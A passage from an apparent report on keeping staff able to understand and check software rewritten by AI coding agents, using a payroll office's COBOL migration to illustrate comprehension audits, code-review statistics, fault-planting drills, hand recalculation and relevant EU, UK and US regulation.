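Even a good record is useless if nobody reads it, and the Finnish accountants rarely opened their software's help function. An AI assistant makes records easier to consult, but staff still have to realise they have something to ask. A link to the decision record beside the overtime rule in the code would help, since anyone about to change the rule, including an AI agent, would see it.

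Some projects record experts' knowledge for AI agents from the start. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a platform that links each piece of an expert's experience to the relevant task, conditions and evidence so that others can review it before using it. Its evaluation measures how well AI agents answer 177 questions using this material, but not whether people learn from it.

### Working beside the expert

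An apprentice can watch an expert work and ask questions at once. If a payroll clerk frowns at a payslip, the apprentice can ask why, whereas an interviewer a month later would not know that she had frowned. The nuclear weapons designers that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied acquired much of their judgement this way. Apprentices also get to practise the work, which they cannot do by reading a document.

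But apprenticeship depends heavily on the teacher. Sullivan and colleagues call it "widely variable" and note that it does not guarantee that trainees encounter every essential skill. The three surgeons in their study were teaching this way when they left out most of their decisions. The IAEA also points out that knowledge passed directly from one person to another leaves no lasting record. If the apprentice resigns, the organisation has to start again, perhaps after the original expert has gone.

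TVA's treatment of Byron, the foreman with the wrench, seems the right model because his colleagues practised with him while he was there, and the film remained for people who came later. In the payroll office, an apprentice could write the decision records while working with the clerk, then try some old cases alone and compare the results with hers. A newcomer is also more likely than an expert to notice which steps need explaining.

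The timing is harder to arrange. Byron's colleagues could tap pipes whenever they liked, but the overtime exception and most of the clerk's corrections come up only once a year. If she leaves in three years, an apprentice who starts now will see about three December runs. An apprentice who starts in her last few months will see none if she retires in November.

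## How can an organisation keep people able to check the new system?

An apprentice who learns the clerk's job can lose the skill if an AI agent then does most of the work, much as the Finnish accountants lost theirs without noticing. An organisation therefore has to keep people in practice and check from time to time whether they still understand the system.

### Examining people instead of code

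Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work. If these people cannot explain it, they have to stop developing and releasing it until they can. The proposal is for companies that use AI to do AI research, where a mistake that nobody understands could end up in a powerful new model.

The auditors are technical experts who work inside the company for months. They follow code changes, experiments and planned releases, and have a budget for a set number of audits. They may choose a piece of work because it is important or new, or because people seem to be reviewing it less closely, but they should also pick some at random. One piece of work can include hundreds of code changes, and whoever directed it and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much an AI wrote.

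If the auditors choose work at random, they can calculate their chance of finding a problem, just as a team can when it replays past transactions. They need nine audits for a better than 90% chance if a quarter of the work would fail, and 45 if only 5% would.

The auditors read the code, results and decision records before announcing the audit to the team. They must then hold the meeting too soon for the team to study for it. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They must also say if they learned an answer only after finishing the work. Someone in the room must be able to explain each important part, but it doesn't have to be the same person for every part.

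The auditors expect a deeper understanding of some subjects than of others. The last column of the table adapts their three tiers to the payroll office.

| Tier | What it covers at an AI company | What it could cover in the payroll office |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its choices | How the new program calculates pay, including rare cases |
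| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | The differences found between the old and new programs |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally | Why the coding agent chose one wording of the code over another |

A fictional example that Claude Fable drafted for the paper shows why follow-up questions are useful. A team has built a program that runs training experiments and promotes the best resulting model. The team leader explains the design well and adds that the program ignores experiments that stop early. A colleague then reads the code and finds that the program gives those experiments the median score of the others, so an unfinished experiment could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though somebody had reviewed every code change.

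In a second example, an engineer cannot say what caused an odd test result, but can list the plausible causes, explain why they decided not to investigate further, and has already logged the question as unresolved. The team passes despite a flaw in the engineer's reasoning, because the audit tests understanding, not scientific judgement. By this standard, the payroll office could pass an audit of the group 7 exception without knowing why the exception exists, if staff could explain what the rule does and show a record of what they had failed to find out.

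Auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less important area and a deadline for closing it. One critical gap causes a failure, and the company must then withhold every system that depends on the work, even from its own staff. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. When an expert leaves, colleagues who want to continue work on an important system get about two months to show that they understand it.

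A payroll office could not copy the halt exactly, because it has to keep paying people. It could instead freeze changes to the new program and keep the old one available until its staff can explain the part they failed on.

### Are reviewers paying less attention?

Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations on GitHub, covering 2,135 projects, to see whether people are checking code less closely. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. For each change accepted into a project, they recorded whether another person had reviewed it and how many comments reviewers had attached to particular lines. They identified AI-written changes by marks that coding tools leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

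The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. Its last two rows follow from the totals that the paper publishes.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that another person reviewed | 77.5% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average length of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 603 lines | 772 lines |
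| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues say suggests that reviewers paid less attention. But reviewers left only about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and the rest of the fall came from longer changes. A reviewer who spends the same time on 603 lines as on 366 is reading less carefully, unless the extra lines are easy to review. They may be, since the count includes automatically generated files.

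The 42 bulk accounts got much less attention. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. But in the projects active throughout, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so most of the apparent decline comes from projects that joined the data later.

The method also misses a lot of AI use because some tools leave no marks. It detected AI in 17% of changes by spring 2026, but many of the changes in the "no AI detected" column probably contain AI-written code too. That could be why comments fell in both columns.

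In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of surveyed developers said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it, most commonly by reading it. They may be reading without commenting, or reading less closely than they think. Neither source measures whether they understood what they read. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing AI-written changes, discusses the danger of accepting code that no person can explain, but did not track whether such code caused more trouble later.

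### Cost, cheating and speed

No company has tried a comprehension audit, so nobody knows whether two auditors would agree or whether audits prevent mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, with no power to stop anything. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the pilot would count as successful only if they agreed at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, the staff could understand their work, or the audit could be bad at finding gaps.

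The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the initial training and setup. That is roughly 50 hours per audit. A leading AI company could easily spare this time, and the researchers argue that sampling keeps the workload modest. A payroll office would need a much less time-consuming check, and might ask an experienced programmer from another department to spend a day on it.

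Staff might also cheat by cramming or by reading out answers from an AI. The short notice, the ban on AI answers and the unscripted follow-up questions make this harder. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect staff from punishment so they have less reason to hide gaps in their knowledge. This protection seems the weakest part of the proposal, because a failed audit can hold up a release the whole company is waiting for, and colleagues will know whose answers caused the delay.

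If people study their code all year because an audit might come, the audit has served its purpose, even if their preparation looks like cheating. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and others in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost disappeared when people knew about the test in advance. Although these were short laboratory tasks, they suggest that staff who expect questions may learn more from the same AI-assisted work.

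The objection about speed is harder to answer, because a company racing its rivals has a strong reason to weaken any check that can stop its work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and published results would make such checks harder to weaken, that companies have their own reasons to avoid losing understanding, and that a legal requirement on all companies would work best. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. However, neither agreement covers testing what the staff understand, and a company that audits itself voluntarily can stop doing so.

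### Slowing the handover

An organisation can also give people more time to learn the new system by replacing the old one in stages, one group of employees or one function at a time. A fault then harms fewer people, and staff can learn each part before the next arrives. An agent can translate a program within days, so the main reason to go slowly is that people need longer than that to learn it.

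The evidence for migrating in stages comes mostly from projects that went wrong without them, such as TSB's, and nobody seems to have compared similar migrations with and without stages. Canada's Phoenix pay system did go live in two stages, eight weeks apart, but the department took four months to recognise how serious the errors were. By then it had already moved everyone to the new system, so it couldn't use what it learned from the first stage. Each stage has to last long enough for people to notice faults, which for the group 7 exception means until after December.

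Replacing the old program in stages also creates problems. The old and new programs must exchange data while both are in use, and an employee who changes jobs in June may move from one to the other halfway through the tax year. Starting with the simplest pay cases, as Gartner recommended for Phoenix, limits the harm from early faults but reveals little about how the new program handles the difficult rules.

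Keeping the old experts through a full yearly cycle can help an organisation catch wrong results that look normal to everyone else. The clerk who corrects group codes every December can recognise such a result, but only if she is still there in December. The best evidence is again from Canada, where the pay centre at Miramichi fell behind after losing experienced advisers, even before the software changed. No study has measured how many faults such experts catch in a new system's first year. Even a full year would not include a rare event such as a 27th payday, so the clerk would have to work through an invented example.

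### Drills, and how nuclear operators requalify

Nuclear power plants have long used regular training and testing to keep operators ready for rare events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to pass an examination to get a licence. They must then complete a retraining programme, which includes a comprehensive written examination, at least every two years, and take a practical test every year. If they fail, the Commission can require more training before they return to licensed work.

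Reactor operators also have to do the job regularly. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls again. Operators also practise emergencies, such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator, even if the plant runs perfectly for decades.

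This is a precedent for testing people regularly and making them practise, but it does not prove the same routine would work for software. A reactor follows well-understood physics and its design seldom changes, whereas an agent might alter a payroll program every week. A wrong payslip is also far less dangerous than a reactor accident, so preventing one justifies less spending.

The payroll office could still train staff with simulations. It could make a test copy of the new program, set the clock to December and plant a few faults. Oertel and colleagues used simple faults, such as adding one to a number or reversing a condition, and made sure that the programs still compiled. In the payroll program, one fault might move the overtime exception from period 25 to period 24. A clerk and a programmer would then have to find and correct the faults without AI before an imaginary payday. Some copies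 should contain no faults, so that staff also practise deciding that a program is correct.

Programmers have proposed many similar exercises. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 articles and other sources, most of them by people who write software. One suggestion is an agent that quizzes developers about new code and blocks a change until they can explain it. Another is to pick the files that change most often and check every quarter whether two engineers can explain each one. Some sources recommend regular coding without AI. The review does not test whether these ideas work.

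*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests asking people to change code some time after an AI helped them write it. This seems particularly suitable for a payroll office because new pay agreements require such changes anyway. If staff can put a new overtime rate into the program themselves, they show that they understand that part of it.

The office could also rotate staff through the manual work so that it does not depend on one person's knowledge, unlike the Finnish accounting firm, which depended on its key user. But moving people around can slow the work. At Lockheed, constant job changes seem to have been a main reason aircraft took longer to build. A sensible compromise would be to move one person at a time and keep the previous person nearby for a few months.

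### Recalculating pay by hand

Sampled recalculation gives people practice and checks the program. After each pay run, a clerk works out some of the payslips from the labour agreement and employees' records before looking at the program's figures. A clerk who sees $300 on the screen first may find a way to arrive at $300.

Suppose the office pays 1,000 people, the program has dropped the exception for group 7, and 12 people in that group worked overtime in December. If a clerk recalculates 60 payslips chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the 12 is about 53%. At 20 minutes per payslip, the check takes 20 hours. If it misses all 12, the next chance to catch the error comes a year later.

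The office can do much better by choosing some cases deliberately. If it has 15 groups with special terms, the clerk can check two payslips from each, 30 in total, in ten hours. As long as the clerk picks people whose special terms applied in that period, the sample is certain to include the missing overtime. The office should also keep checking a smaller random sample, since it may not know about all its special cases.

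The clerk still needs a rule to calculate from. Nobody has found the agreement behind the group 7 exception, so the clerk can only use the decision record, in which the head of payroll chose to keep double time for now. Recalculation can show that the program departs from this decision, but not that the decision was wrong. Nobody has measured how much regular recalculation helps a clerk's skills either, though the Finnish accountants recovered theirs mainly by doing the work by hand.

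### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that people understand a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI must enable its overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to spot anomalies. The aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

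Article 14 does not apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes uses in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

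Even then, Article 14 would not cover the new payroll program. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*. A finished program that pays double time if the group code is 7 follows a fixed rule and infers nothing, even if an AI wrote it. The agent that wrote it is an AI system, but writing software is not in itself one of the high-risk uses. The Act's duty on staff knowledge would apply to an office that uses a coding agent, but it concerns knowledge of AI, not of overtime rules. The July regulation also weakened this duty, so that an office must take measures to support its staff's learning rather than ensure that they know enough.

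Financial companies face broader rules that cover ordinary software. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to test, approve and record changes to their systems. Most must also assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year. Senior managers have final responsibility and must keep their knowledge of technology risks up to date. A bank that let an agent rewrite its payments system without proper tests could break the law, but the Act does not require anyone to show that they can explain the new code.

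British rules in force since March 2022 require banks, insurers and some other financial companies to identify their important services and decide how much disruption to each is tolerable. They must then map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service depends on. The mapping could reveal that a service relies on one programmer who is about to retire. But the rules are mainly about disruption, and a program can pay the wrong amount every month without disrupting the service.

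The United States has taken the opposite approach to bank models. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of banks' statistical models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind it. The guidance, which is not binding, would therefore cover neither a coding agent nor a payroll program it writes. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by Roval AI, a company in this market, points out that the regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The regulators also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, so this gap may be temporary.

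None of these rules would require an organisation to prove that its staff can explain a program that an AI rewrote, so it would have to choose to do so.

### A plan for the payroll office

Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. The payroll office could start by listing the tasks each person must be able to do without AI.

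| Who | What they must be able to do | How the office checks |
|---|---|---|
| Two payroll clerks | Work out a payslip from the agreement and the decision records, and explain any manual corrections | Recalculation after each pay run |
| Two programmers | Trace a wrong payment through the new program and change a pay rule | A yearly drill with planted faults, and real changes to the rules |
| A labour lawyer | Name the agreement, law or court order behind each unusual rule, or say that nobody has found one | A review of the decision records each autumn |
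| The head of payroll | Decide disputed cases and order a return to the old program | A yearly rehearsal of the return |

The office needs two clerks and two programmers in case one is ill, on holiday or about to resign. A very small office might share the second programmer with another employer or pay an outside specialist to be available before each payday.

If the new program starts paying people next spring, the old one should keep processing the same data for a year without issuing payments, so that staff can compare the results for all 26 pay periods, including the one in December. If renting the mainframe is too expensive, the office may be able to run the old COBOL on an ordinary computer, as researchers did when they tested COBOL-to-Java translations. When a new pay agreement comes into force, the programmers will have to change both programs, which adds work but also gives them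 useful practice.

The last COBOL programmer retires this year, before any of this begins, so the office should agree now to pay him as a consultant until the following spring. It should also keep the clerk's job at least that long. It should not count on savings from cutting posts before then, a mistake Canada made with its Phoenix pay system.

The office could switch the old program off once it has met four conditions:

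- Both programs have processed a full year of pay, and somebody with authority over pay has approved every remaining difference.
- The people in the table have passed their checks, and the programmers have made at least one real change to the pay rules without an agent.
- Every rule whose reason is unknown has a decision record and a person responsible for it.
- Staff have restored the old program from its archive and used it to reproduce a past pay run.

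If the office has not met the conditions after a year, the old program should keep running while staff work on whatever is missing. By then the new program will have been paying people correctly for months, but staff may have had no reason to look inside it. The second condition therefore still matters, even though a manager will be tempted to waive it because the program works.

After switching off the old program, the office should keep its source code and a copy it can still run. An employee in group 7 may dispute a payslip years later, and somebody will have to find out what the old program would have calculated.
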